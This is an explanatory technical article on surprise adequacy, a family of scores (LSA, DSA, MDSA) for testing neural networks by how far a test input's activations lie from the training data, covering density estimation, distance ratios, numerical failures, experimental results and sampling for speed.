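# Surprise adequacy: scoring neural network tests by how unusual their activations are

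## Testing a neural network against what it was trained on

Surprise adequacy is a family of scores that measure how far a neural network's internal response to a test input is from its responses to the training data, the examples it learned from. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced the idea in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. The term "adequacy" comes from software engineering, where it means how thorough a set of tests is. A tester can use the scores to find inputs the network will probably get wrong, or to judge whether a set of tests is varied enough.

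### Layers, activations and outputs

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training examples. In an image classifier, the early layers tend to respond to edges and colours and the deeper ones to larger parts such as noses or wheels, though individual neurons do not always correspond to anything a person could name.

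The last layer of a classifier usually has one neuron per class. A function called softmax turns that layer's raw numbers into positive values that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For a handwritten 7, a digit classifier might put 0.90 on "7", 0.06 on "1" and divide the remaining 0.04 among the other eight digits. The class with the largest value is the prediction. These values are not reliable probabilities, since a network can put 0.99 on a wrong answer. Still, they measure how unsure a model is and take little computation, so they are a natural baseline for more elaborate scores.

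### What adequacy means for ordinary software

A tester can never run a program on every possible input, so someone has to decide when the testing is enough. A test adequacy criterion is a rule for making that decision. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, describes two forms of criterion. One is a stopping rule, which gives a yes or a no, and the other is a measurement between 0 and 1. Any measurement becomes a stopping rule once the tester sets a pass mark.

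The familiar test adequacy criteria count pieces of code, because tests cannot reveal a bug on a line they never run. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of its control transfers that they execute, so fully covering an "if" requires one test where the condition holds and one where it fails. But full coverage does not show that a program is correct. In the 1970s Goodenough and Gerhart wanted criteria under which passing the tests would imply that a program had no errors, but no computable criterion can meet their conditions. Two decades later, Zhu and colleagues found that the exact relationship between a criterion and the reliability of the tested software was still unclear.

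The code of a trained neural network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and practically every input runs through the same lines. The difference between a good network and a bad one is in the weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage on fifteen networks, for tasks from digit recognition to steering a car, and found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to execute 100% of the code in every one. After those ten inputs, code coverage gives a tester no reason to add more.

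### Counting neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input drives above a threshold. In their example, a picture of a red car pushes five of eight neurons above zero, so its coverage is 62.5%. With a threshold of 0.75, the same ten random inputs that had run every line of code achieved neuron coverage of 0.3% to 33.1%, which left room for improvement. The amount of room depends on the threshold, which the tester has to choose.

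Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with a range. They first ran the training data through the network and noted the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. From these ranges they defined several criteria:

- k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections, and gives the share of all sections, over all neurons, that the tests hit.
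- Neuron boundary coverage looks outside the range. Each neuron has one region below its training minimum and one above its maximum, and the criterion gives the share of these regions that the tests reach.
- Strong neuron activation coverage keeps only the upper side: the share of neurons that some test drives above their training maximum.

Ma and colleagues tested whether these figures track anything useful by taking the 10,000 standard test images for a small digit classifier and adding 10,000 images altered to fool it. K-multisection coverage, with k set to 10,000, rose from 39.7% to 52.3%, and boundary coverage rose from 9.1% to 16.2%. They took such rises as a sign that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because these counts can never fall when a tester adds inputs, and any 10,000 new images would probably have produced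 some of the rise. *Machine Learning Testing*, a 2019 survey of the field by Zhang, Harman and colleagues, also cites initial experiments on natural inputs that found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage of this kind and the number of its inputs that the network misclassified.

### The case for measuring surprise

Kim and colleagues made two complaints about these criteria in 2018. The first was that a count over neurons barely distinguishes one input from another. In k-multisection coverage with k set to 1,000, a single image gives each neuron one activation, which can fall in only one of that neuron's 1,000 sections. Nearly every image therefore scores 1/1,000, or slightly less if some activations fall outside the training range. Plain neuron coverage does vary from image to image, but it is not clear why an image that activates more neurons should be a better test.

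The other complaint is that counting ignores how far a test input's activations are from those seen in training. Suppose a neuron's activations ranged from 0 to 4 over the training data. Test inputs that drive it to 4.01 and to 40 count equally as "above the range", although only the second is far from anything in training.

In the longer journal version, *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) added that nobody understands what an individual neuron does in a network of practical size, so nobody can say what a tester gains by covering one more. That is a fair point, but it still applies when the count is replaced by a distance computed over the same neurons.

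Surprise adequacy instead measures how much each input differs from the training data, on a continuous scale, because a network is more likely to go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The paper that introduced the measure describes a good test input as "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". Testers learn little from familiar inputs, which the network handles without trouble, and they waste effort on inputs so strange that they are unlikely to turn up in use, such as a photograph of a traffic sign given to an animal classifier.

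Kim and colleagues recommended moderate surprise for a single input, but they wanted a whole test suite to range from inputs much like the training data to ones very different from it. They therefore proposed surprise coverage, the share of preset score intervals that a suite reaches. Neither recommendation defines how much surprise is too much, so the tester has to decide.

### From activations to a score

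All versions of surprise adequacy share one procedure:

1. Choose the neurons to record, in practice usually those of one layer.
2. Run the training data through the finished network and store an activation trace for each example. The activation trace is the list of numbers that the chosen neurons output for one input. With 50,000 training images and a layer of 100 neurons, this gives 50,000 lists of 100 numbers.
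3. Run the new input through the network and record its trace, along with the predicted class if the network is a classifier.
4. Compare the new trace with the stored ones. The result is a single number, the surprise score.
5. Repeat for the other test inputs, then rank them by score or sort them into intervals.

The versions differ in how they compare the new trace with the training traces. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how dense the training traces are around the new one. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) uses distances to the nearest training traces. Mahalanobis-distance surprise adequacy (MDSA) uses the distance to the mean of the training traces, scaled by how they vary and correlate.

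For a classifier, testers usually compare a new input mainly with training examples of the class the network predicts for it. As Kim and colleagues explained, an input can be unusual for its class without being unusual for the training set as a whole. For example, if the network classifies a blurred 7 as a 1, the image's activation trace may be ordinary among the traces of all ten digits but unusual among those of the 1s. The method needs only the predicted class, not the true label, so a tester can score thousands of unlabelled images before paying anyone to label them.

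Surprise adequacy assumes, as Kim and colleagues stated openly, that the activation traces over all the neurons fully capture the network's behaviour on a set of inputs. In one sense this is close to trivial, because a network's output follows from its activations. But the scores need a stronger assumption, that a large distance between traces goes with a difference in behaviour that matters to the tester. There are exceptions, since two inputs on either side of a class boundary can have almost the same trace and get different predictions, and two inputs with very different traces can both be classified correctly. Experiments are needed to show whether distance is informative despite these exceptions.

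The method also doesn't fully meet this assumption in practice, because Kim and colleagues found it infeasible to compute the density-based score over all neurons and used a single layer instead. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) lists the choice of layer as a known weakness of the method, since it can change the results a great deal.

### Unusual inputs, and how to tell whether a score finds them

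To test a surprise score, researchers need inputs that they already know to be unusual. Many experiments use adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that the model errs. To a person the altered image looks much the same as before. Four methods of making them, known as attacks, recur in this literature, and Ma and colleagues describe how each works:

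- The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) works out, for every pixel, which direction of change increases the network's error, and shifts all the pixels by the same small amount in those directions.
- The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) does this repeatedly in smaller steps, and keeps the result within a fixed distance of the original. Kim and colleagues use two variants, BIM-A and BIM-B.
- The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) aims at a particular wrong class. It raises the network's output for that class and lowers the others.
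- The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) treats the task as an optimisation problem, in which the image should change as little as possible while the error grows.

All four build their images against a particular network, so the same digit yields different images for different networks. This makes adversarial examples easy to produce in large numbers, but they are a special kind of input that a car's camera does not produce by accident. A score that catches them may or may not catch ordinary mistakes. Zhang and colleagues list the relation between adversarial examples, natural errors and surprise as future work.

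An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the inputs the training data was drawn from, such as a photograph spoiled by heavy noise. Weiss and colleagues treat adversarial images as one kind of out-of-distribution input. A network may still classify a noisy photograph correctly, so a score can be good at detecting unusual inputs but bad at predicting mistakes, or the reverse.

The usual measure of detection is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen unusual input above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means that the score ranks the inputs backwards. Some papers report the AUC as a percentage. Because the AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold, it is convenient for comparing methods, but it does not show how many false alarms to expect from a detector in use, where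 unusual inputs may be rare.

Rank correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the same inputs. The coefficient is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Only the order counts, so the two scores can be in different units.

### Early uptake

Weiss and colleagues also went through the papers that had cited the 2018 article. Google Scholar listed 105 citations on 15 January 2021. After removing invalid entries, duplicates and papers in languages other than English, they had 83. Of these, 66 only mentioned surprise adequacy, mostly among related work, and 15 used it in an experiment. (The two figures leave two papers unaccounted for.)

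Seven of the 15 used the scores as a baseline for a new technique, which outperformed them. Another four used the scores to check existing methods, and the last four built them into a larger method, for instance to calibrate a model's confidence. Weiss and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the seven new techniques had other aims, such as ordering test inputs, and that none offered a new adequacy criterion. That seems not quite right, because Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, list one of the seven, DeepImportance, as the source of its own coverage criterion. Their survey covers 89 papers published from October 2017 to April 2025. Activity dipped slightly in 2021, which they connect with growing scepticism about the reliability of coverage criteria, and picked up again from 2022.

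## Scoring an input by the estimated density of its activations

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) gives an input a high score if few training inputs produced similar activations. To compute it, a tester first uses kernel density estimation to estimate the density of the stored activation traces, which is high where traces are close together and low where they are scarce.

### Kernel density estimation

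For a single neuron, each trace is one number. The simplest way to estimate the density is with a histogram, which divides the number line into bins and counts the training activations in each. The estimate is jagged and depends on where the bins start. It is also zero for every value outside the occupied bins, however far away the value is.

Kernel density estimation replaces the bins with a smooth bump centred on each training activation. The density at any point is the average height of all the bumps at that point. The shape of the bump is the kernel, here the Gaussian or bell curve, and its width is the bandwidth, h. For n training activations a₁ to aₙ, the estimated density at a new activation a is

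f(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ((a − aᵢ)/h) / h

where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) is the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. LSA is −log f(a), using the natural logarithm, so it rises as the density falls.

Suppose the training activations are 0, 1 and 2 and the bandwidth is 1. At a new activation of 1, the bump centred on 1 has a height of 0.399 and the other two have a height of 0.242. The average is 0.294, which gives an LSA of about 1.22. At a new activation of 5, the three heights are 0.0000015, 0.00013 and 0.0044. Their average is about 0.0015, which gives an LSA of about 6.49. The bump centred on 2 contributes 97% of that density, so the score of a remote input depends almost entirely on the training activations nearest to it.

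The scores also depend on the bandwidth:

| Bandwidth | LSA of activation 1 | LSA of activation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 19.32 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 6.49 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 3.40 |

Activation 5 is more surprising in every row. With more data, the bandwidth can also change the order, because the score depends mostly on the nearest few traces when the bumps are narrow and on all the traces when they are wide. In experiments with 100 retrained networks, Weiss and colleagues found that the bandwidth affected both how well LSA detected unusual inputs and how much the result varied between networks.

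### The settings of LSA

With a whole layer of d neurons, each trace is a point in d-dimensional space and each bump spreads in d directions. Kim and colleagues defined the score as

LSA(x) = −log [ (1/n) Σᵢ K_H(α(x) − α(xᵢ)) ]

where α(x) is the activation trace of the new input, α(xᵢ) are the traces of the training inputs, and K_H is a Gaussian bump whose width in each direction comes from a matrix H.

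They set H with Scott's rule, a standard formula that needs no tuning. SciPy, the library their code uses, starts from the covariance matrix of the training traces, which records how much each neuron's activation varies and how each pair varies together. It then multiplies the spread in every direction by n^(−1/(d+4)), so the bumps get narrower with more traces (n) and wider with more neurons (d). For example, the activations 0, 1 and 2 of a single neuron have a standard deviation of 1, so Scott's rule would give them a bandwidth of 3^(−1/5), or about 0.80.

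For a classifier, Kim and colleagues made a separate density estimate for each predicted class. A network that outputs a steering angle has no classes, so they used all the training traces to make one estimate.

They discarded every neuron in the chosen layer whose activation had a variance below 10⁻⁵ over the training data, both to save computation and because they reasoned that a neuron that hardly varies adds little information.

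The scores have no fixed scale. A density can exceed 1 when the traces are packed tightly, and LSA is then negative. For surprise coverage, Kim and colleagues had to choose a range of scores by hand for each network. They used −180 to 2,000 for a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), 0 to 2,500 for one that reads photographed house numbers (SVHN), and −70 to 0 for Chauffeur, a steering network. A tester therefore needs to know the network, the layer and the settings to interpret a score of 50.

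The estimate also needs the training traces, which outside testers often cannot compute because they have no access to the training data. *DANDI Diffusion as Normative Distribution for Deep Neural Network Input*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes using images generated by Stable Diffusion instead.

### The adversarial-example detector behind it

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, had already used nearly the same score as LSA to detect adversarial examples. They reasoned that natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and that an attack pushes an image off that part. The image's activation trace should then be some distance from those of real members of the class the network wrongly predicts. So they estimated the density of each class in the last hidden layer, and flagged an image when the negative logarithm of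 its density under the predicted class exceeded a threshold.

To check the reasoning, they followed a few digits through the Basic Iterative Method one step at a time. The density under the original class fell, the density under the eventual wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the prediction changed. They also found that attacked images had a lower density than the originals for 90.5% to 98.5% of MNIST images, depending on the attack, and for 70.1% to 98.8% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The percentages were mostly similar when they compared each attacked image with a copy that had random noise of the same size, so altering pixels did not by itself explain the drop.

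Feinman and colleagues noted that a density score can miss an attack that moves a trace very close to the training traces of the wrong class, because the image then looks ordinary for that class. They therefore also measured prediction uncertainty by running the network 50 times, with a random set of neurons switched off each time, and recording how much the outputs varied. A simple classifier that combined the two scores detected adversarial images with an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, and did better than either score alone.

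The BIM-B attack shows most clearly why the combination helped. This attack keeps altering the image long after the prediction has changed, which pushes it far into the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the network was more uncertain about the attacked image than about the original in only 4.0% of cases, but the attacked image had a lower density in 98.8%. So a density score can carry information that uncertainty lacks, at least for images deliberately pushed far past a class boundary. Feinman and colleagues used only test images that the network had originally classified correctly, so their results don't establish whether this also holds for ordinary mistakes.

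Kim and colleagues presented LSA as an extension of this work. They moved it from security to testing, tried it on layers other than the last and on steering networks, and used the scores to rank tests and measure coverage. They also set the bandwidth by Scott's rule, whereas Feinman and colleagues, in *detecting adversarial samples*, the code for the 2017 paper, fixed it at values tuned for each dataset (1.20 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.00 for SVHN). That code also groups training images by true label instead of predicted label, which makes little difference for a network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly.

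The shape of the bump also changed, which is less visible but probably more important. Feinman and colleagues used a round bump, equally wide in every direction, so a neuron that barely varies has almost no influence. Suppose a neuron has a variance of 10⁻⁵ in training and a new input shifts it by 0.1. With a round bump of width 1.20, the shift adds about 0.003 to the score. Under Scott's rule, the bump is as narrow in that direction as the training data is, and the same shift can add several hundred. The argument that low-variance neurons contribute little is therefore sound for the round bump, but in the version that Kim and colleagues used, removing those neurons is better understood as a way to keep a few nearly constant neurons from dominating the score.

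### Why many neurons are a problem

Density estimation works well in one or two dimensions but gets steadily worse as dimensions are added, partly because the data becomes sparse. Splitting the range of each of 100 neurons into a lower and an upper half gives 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A training set of 50,000 images leaves almost all of them empty, and the estimate there depends more on the assumed shape of the bump than on any data.

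Distances also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. The distance between two random points with independent, normally distributed coordinates typically varies by about 7% around its average in 100 dimensions, and by about 0.7% in 10,000. A near trace is then only slightly nearer than a typical one, and small errors in how the method scales individual neurons can change which traces count as near. The effect is weaker in a real layer, because its neurons are correlated, but it doesn't disappear.

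Scott's rule responds to sparse data by widening the bumps. With 5,000 training traces, roughly the number for one digit in MNIST, the factor is 0.18 for one neuron and 0.93 for 120. In the second case each bump is almost as wide as the entire class. If the traces of a class form two tight clusters, bumps of that width fill the gap between them almost completely, and an input that falls in the gap looks ordinary. (Later variants of the score use Gaussian mixtures to model such clusters separately.)

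The software also has to invert the covariance matrix to shape the bumps. If the training traces do not vary at all in some direction, the matrix is singular, meaning it has no inverse. This happens when one neuron's activation is constant or is an exact combination of other neurons' activations. It also happens whenever there are no more traces than neurons, because 50 traces, for example, can vary in at most 49 independent directions. Even a nearly singular matrix causes trouble, because inverting it greatly magnifies rounding errors.

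### When the estimate fails

As early as 2018, a loss of numerical precision kept Kim and colleagues from computing LSA over all neurons, although by their count their digit classifier had only 320.

In the 2023 experiments, estimation also failed when there was too little training data. Kim and colleagues tried to save time by computing scores from a random sample of the training set. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the estimate failed with a 10% sample, or roughly 128 images per class, but worked with 30%. The 10% sample also failed on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With about 50 images per class for a layer of 64 neurons, the covariance matrices were bound to be singular and so could not be inverted. Where LSA did run on a 10% sample, it ranked inputs much as it did with the full data, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.98.

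In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) presented a more robust implementation. It lets the tester keep a set number of neurons, chosen in order of decreasing variance. It also adds a small amount to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, which gives every direction some variance and makes the matrix invertible. They reported that these steps removed most crashes. However, the added amount then sets the scale in directions where the training data never varied. If it is 10⁻⁶, a deviation of just 0.01 in such a direction raises a new trace's surprise by at least 50.

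If the estimate still fails, the program returns a surprise of 0. Weiss and Tonella described such failures as very rare. But 0 is an ordinary LSA value, and where it ranks depends on the network. In the ranges that Kim and colleagues chose, 0 is at the bottom for SVHN, near the bottom for MNIST, and at the top for Chauffeur. A tester who checks the most surprising inputs first would therefore reach the inputs whose estimates failed last or nearly last for SVHN and MNIST, but first for Chauffeur.

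The failures are also likely to be concentrated in particular classes. The covariance matrix is computed from the training traces of one class, so if it can't be inverted, every input that the network assigns to that class gets a 0. The classes most at risk are those with the fewest training examples, which are often the ones a network handles worst. A missing value would be safer, because the tester could see that these inputs have no score. Weiss and Tonella acknowledge in the software's documentation, dnn-tip's *Surprise Adequacy*, that the density estimate is numerically unstable and suggest that users may do better with the Mahalanobis version.

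### An experiment with the variance filter

Kim and colleagues tested in 2023 how much the removal of low-variance neurons matters. They varied the threshold and measured how well each score separated adversarial images from ordinary test images. These are the AUC percentages for LSA in the last hidden layer of their MNIST classifier, which has 128 neurons:

| Variance threshold | Neurons kept | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
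|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4 | 83.78 | 57.15 | 73.41 | 76.54 | 61.47 |
| 10⁻³ | 70 | 91.57 | 80.49 | 90.59 | 95.97 | 61.64 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 111 | 90.13 | 78.48 | 86.21 | 95.78 | 64.45 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 120 | 90.15 | 78.30 | 85.93 | 95.77 | 33.64 |
| No filter | 128 | 89.86 | 78.89 | 85.43 | 95.74 | 68.88 |

In the last column, LSA with no filter detects C&W images with an AUC of 68.88%. The default threshold of 10⁻⁵ removes only eight neurons, but the AUC is then oddly low at 33.64%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Removing nine more neurons brings it back up to 64.45%.

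If this is correct, eight nearly constant neurons determine whether C&W images look more or less surprising than ordinary digits. That is possible, because the covariance scaling strongly magnifies such neurons. Kim and colleagues explained another low figure in the same layer by saying that the C&W images really did have lower surprise than the originals. But the same eight neurons change the results for the other four attacks by no more than 0.6 points, and it is hard to see why the ranking would reverse at 120 neurons and reverse back at 111.

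A more likely cause is how Kim and colleagues measured detection. In their experiment on the choice of layer, they computed the AUC from the output of a logistic regression, a simple classifier, rather than from the raw scores. They trained it on the scores of 1% of the images, which for MNIST means about 100 ordinary and 100 adversarial ones, and tested it on the rest. If the filter experiment used the same procedure, the regression had to learn from a small sample whether high surprise indicates an attack or the opposite. The separation is weak for C&W images, so a few extreme scores could have made it learn the wrong direction. An AUC with the direction reversed is 100 minus the correct value, and 100 − 33.64 is 66.36, which is between the neighbouring results of 64.45 and 68.88.

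On that reading, LSA itself is fairly stable and is a mediocre detector of C&W images at every threshold. On the other reading, its results depend on a handful of neurons that hardly respond to any input. An AUC computed directly from the scores, with high surprise always counting as unusual, would show which reading is correct. On either reading, Kim and colleagues' 2018 claim that the choice of neurons has limited impact on LSA is too strong, and their own results for different layers also contradict it.

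The wider experiment gives only loose guidance on where to set the variance threshold. On CIFAR-10, raising it to 10⁻³ removed 57 of 128 neurons and improved the detection of FGSM images from 60.65% to 70.58%, but lowered it for C&W images from 50.26% to 46.95%. Because variance depends on the scale of a layer's activations, a threshold of 10⁻² removed every neuron on CIFAR-10 but only one of 128 on SVHN. On ImageNet, LSA could not run at the default of 10⁻⁵. Kim and colleagues found that 10⁻³ gave the best AUC most often on MNIST and CIFAR-10, across all three versions of surprise adequacy, but a tester would need a set of inputs known to be unusual to check whether that value suits a different network.

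## Scoring an input by its distance to the nearest training activations

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) uses straight-line (Euclidean) distances between activation traces. It needs no density estimate or covariance matrix, so it avoids the numerical failures of LSA. Both scores are still in use. *ADEPT* (2026), a toolkit that runs several test adequacy measures through one interface, offers LSA and DSA as its two versions of surprise adequacy.

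### Two distances and their ratio

To score a new input x, a tester takes four steps:

1. Run x through the network, and record its activation trace α(x) and its predicted class c.
2. Among the training inputs that the network also assigns to c, find the one whose trace is nearest to α(x). This is the reference input, xₐ, and the distance between the two traces is dist_a.
3. Among the training inputs that the network assigns to any other class, find the one whose trace is nearest to the trace of xₐ. The distance between these two traces is dist_b.
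4. Divide the first distance by the second: DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b.

The second distance starts from the reference trace, not the new input, so the new input affects it only by determining which trace is the reference. The training inputs, like the new input, are grouped by the network's predictions rather than their true labels.

A score of 1 means that the input is as far from its own class as the reference trace is from the nearest other class. A training input scores 0, because the nearest trace is its own. Since the score is a ratio of distances, doubling every activation leaves it unchanged, which makes scores from different networks easier to compare than LSA scores. In 2023, Kim and colleagues set ranges for surprise coverage on four image classifiers. The upper limits for DSA were all between 2 and 3.2, while those for LSA differed widely.

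Plain distances, like round bumps, give little influence to a neuron whose activation barely varies. In the variance-filter experiment on MNIST, LSA's AUC for C&W images varied widely, but DSA's stayed between 96.33% and 97.15% with 70 to 128 neurons. However, DSA doesn't adjust for scale, so a few neurons with very large activations can dominate the distance.

### Ambiguous inputs and novel ones

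Kim and colleagues argued in 2018 that inputs near a class boundary are more surprising and make more valuable tests. They designed DSA to exploit those boundaries, but the formula does so only loosely.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so that each trace is a point in the plane. Class A has training traces at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and class B has one at (4, 0). The network assigns two new inputs to class A:

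| | Input between the classes | Input on the far side of A |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | (2.5, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Reference trace | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| dist_a | 1.5 | 2 |
| dist_b | 3 | 4 |
| DSA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance from the new input to class B | 1.5 | 6 |

The first input is ambiguous because it is equally far from both classes. The second is novel because it is some distance from anything in training, though clearly nearer to one class. They get the same score because dist_b does not depend on the direction in which the new input lies. Any input that is 1.5 from (1, 0) and has that trace as its reference scores 0.5.

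The boundary has some effect on the score through the reference trace. The trace at (1, 0) is closer to class B than the one at (0, 0), so an input 1.5 away from its reference trace scores 0.5 if that trace is (1, 0) and 0.375 if it is (0, 0). DSA does not always favour inputs close to other classes, although *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, describes it as favouring inputs that are both atypical for their predicted class and close to other classes.

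A tester's next step depends on whether an input is ambiguous or novel. If an image could be either a 0 or a 7, more training data will not settle which it is, but a novel image may be of a kind that the training set lacks.

A related score, the Trust Score, measures both distances from the new input. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted class. A higher score means the prediction is more trustworthy. In the example, the ambiguous input gets 1.5/1.5 = 1 and the novel one gets 6/2 = 3, so the Trust Score separates them. But it barely separates an extremely novel input from the ambiguous one. An input at (−100, 0) gets 104/100 = 1.04, while its DSA is 100/4 = 25.

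Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, tested whether surprise scores detect ambiguous inputs. They generated images that a person could assign to either of two classes, such as a shape that combines a 0 and a 7, and put some of them in the training data. DSA separated new ambiguous images from ordinary ones with an AUC of only 0.48 on MNIST and 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Its AUC was between 0.85 and 0.98 for adversarial images, corrupted images and images from the wrong dataset.

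The test was hard on DSA by design, since new ambiguous images had close neighbours in the training data. A network that had never seen such images might well have given them higher scores. Even so, if DSA reliably rewarded closeness to a class boundary, these images should have scored high anyway, and on Fashion-MNIST they mostly scored lower than ordinary ones. (Scores based on the network's softmax outputs detected them far better.)

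### Why DSA needs classes

DSA uses the predicted class to choose a reference trace and the other classes to compute dist_b. A network that outputs a steering angle has no classes, so the ratio is undefined for regression, and Kim and colleagues left both of their steering networks out of the DSA experiments.

They also argued, less convincingly, that without class boundaries an input can be far from a training trace and still lie in a crowded part of the space. That is true of a training trace picked at random, but if even the nearest trace is far away, the input cannot be in a crowded part. The real problem is that regression has no dist_b to compare distances with, so we can't tell whether a distance of 2 is large.

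The numerator can be useful alone, because ranking inputs doesn't require a reference distance. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict properties of materials, includes the average distance to the 20 or 50 nearest training traces among its 17 detectors of unusual inputs.

### The effect of a single stray training point

DSA depends on just two training traces, so one bad trace can change a score greatly. Suppose the training data for class A also contains a corrupted image with a trace at (−2.2, 0). That trace becomes the reference for the novel input at (−2, 0). It is only 0.2 from the input and 6.2 from class B, so the input's score falls from 0.5 to about 0.03 and the input looks ordinary.

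A stray trace of another class has the opposite effect. An input at (1, 0.2) normally scores 0.2/3, or about 0.07. If a training image that the network assigns to class B has a trace at (1.1, 0), dist_b shrinks to 0.1 and the same input scores 2.

A mislabelled training image can do either kind of damage if the network has learned the wrong label. If the network classifies the image correctly, the label does no harm, because DSA uses predicted classes.

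Weiss and colleagues raised the first of these problems in 2021, that an unusual input gets a score that is too low if it lies near noise in the training set. Jiang and colleagues had already dealt with it in the Trust Score by first removing a chosen fraction of each class's training points, those farthest from their tenth-nearest neighbour. For larger datasets they skipped this step to save time and still got reasonable results.

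### Run time

DSA compares every test input with the whole training set. For MNIST, with 10,000 test images and 60,000 training images, this takes 600 million distance calculations. About a tenth of them are used to find the reference traces, since the program searches only one of the ten classes for each input, and the rest are used to find dist_b.

Weiss and colleagues rewrote the original code without changing the scores it produces. Their version processes whole arrays at once instead of looping through them, divides batches of inputs among processor cores, and gets the prediction and the activation trace from a single run of the network instead of two. They timed the scoring of the MNIST test set on two machines, in minutes and seconds:

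| | Laptop | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, original code | 4:44 | 2:12 |
| DSA, rewritten, one thread | 0:24 | 0:25 |
| DSA, rewritten, several threads | 0:13 | 0:04 |
| LSA, rewritten | 0:04 | 0:12 |

The largest gain was on the desktop, where DSA became 33 times faster. Weiss and colleagues concluded that DSA was now the faster of the two scores for problems of this size, but this was true only on the desktop. The times come from a single run and exclude one-time work for each network, such as collecting the training traces.

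Because dist_b depends only on the reference trace, a program could also save computation by calculating it once for every training trace and looking it up afterwards. For MNIST, this would require calculating about 1.6 billion distances in advance, so it would reduce the total computation only after about three test sets of 10,000 images.

With either change, the computation time still grows with the number of test inputs multiplied by the number of training inputs. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 1.28 million training images, the product is 64 billion. In 2023, Kim and colleagues reported LSA and MDSA for ImageNet, but not DSA.

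### Scoring with part of the training data

The obvious remedy is to compare new inputs with fewer training traces. Weiss and colleagues expected each extra training input to improve the scores by less than the one before, and they tried three ways of choosing a sample:

- Uniform sampling picks training inputs at random, which on average preserves their distribution.
- Unsurprising-first sampling keeps the inputs with the lowest LSA in each predicted class. Its purpose is to leave out noise and outliers, so that an odd input cannot get a low score by lying near one.
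- Neighbour-free sampling removes near-duplicates, so that no two remaining traces of the same predicted class are within a small distance ε of each other. Removing one of two such traces can lengthen the distance from a new input to its nearest trace by at most ε. The tester has to find by trial the ε that gives a sample of the desired size.

The results are averages over 100 separately trained networks. With a third of the training data, the AUC for detecting adversarial images fell by less than 1% under uniform and neighbour-free sampling, and by less than 2% under unsurprising-first sampling. All three sampling methods did well on corrupted images, with uniform sampling slightly ahead.

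So the simplest method did at least as well as the two that Weiss and colleagues had designed to address DSA's weaknesses. This may not hold on other datasets. MNIST is small and clean, so a filter that discards the least typical digits has little noise to remove, and it also discards legitimate examples of unusual handwriting. Unsurprising-first sampling might do better on a noisy training set, and Weiss and colleagues recommended further tests on such data.

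The 2023 sampling experiment by Kim and colleagues, which used uniform samples, covered DSA as well. These are the rank correlations between DSA computed from a sample and DSA computed from the full training set, averaged over 20 samples:

| Dataset | 10% sample | 30% sample | 70% sample | Speed-up at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 11.2 times |
| SVHN | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 13.4 times |
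| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 10.3 times |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 8.6 times |

For SVHN the time fell from about 30 minutes to just over two. Kim and colleagues considered all these correlations high enough to use a sample in place of the full data. But sampling degrades DSA more than LSA, because a sample of one in ten leaves out the original reference trace nine times out of ten, and a more distant trace replaces it.

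Many images can therefore change rank even with a correlation of 0.80. This matters little to a tester who only wants to separate attacked images from ordinary ones, since the two groups can stay apart while the order within each changes. It matters more to a tester who can label only the 100 most surprising images, because the correlation covers the whole list and doesn't show how many of those 100 would be the same.

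Sampling also changes the scores. With fewer traces to choose from, dist_a can only grow or stay the same, while dist_b can rise or fall because the reference may change. A tester who sets an alarm threshold on the full data would need to recheck it after switching to a sample.

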